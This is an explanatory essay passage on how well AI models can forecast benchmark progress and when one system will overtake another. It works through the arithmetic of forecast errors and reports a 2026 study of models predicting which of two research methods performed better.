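Underestimating two systems' progress can delay the predicted date of parity or leave it unchanged. The date is still right if the forecaster underestimates both systems' yearly gains by the same number of points, because the errors cancel. But if the forecaster thinks both are improving at half their true rate, the predicted wait is twice as long as it should be. For example, if the trailing system gains 32 points a year and the leader gains 28, a 10-point gap closes in two and a half years. A forecaster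 who estimated the gains at 16 and 14 would predict five years.

More direct evidence comes from tests in which models predict benchmark results. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* found that models have difficulty predicting exact scores. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) set an easier task, in which a model reads descriptions of two research methods, with names and results removed, and predicts which did better on a particular benchmark. The researchers built 11,488 such pairs from 724 public leaderboards, mostly in language processing.

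GPT-5 chose correctly 61.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 77.1% after training on more than 10,000 pairs with known winners. A version trained to explain its choice reached 71.4%. Training on past comparisons evidently mattered more than general ability, and chatbots normally haven't had that training.

The programmer's question is harder than this task. Mule and colleagues excluded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.8 standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard, so their models did not face the near-ties that are common among leading AI systems. Their models could also read how each method worked, whereas companies publish little about how they build their best systems and nothing about most of those still in development.

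No study appears to have asked models when they would overtake a named rival and then checked whether the predicted dates were right. A chatbot could still give a user a more useful answer than "soon" by stating the gap between the two models, how fast each is improving, and the test and period those figures come from. The user could then recalculate the trends from a different starting date to see whether the prediction still holds.
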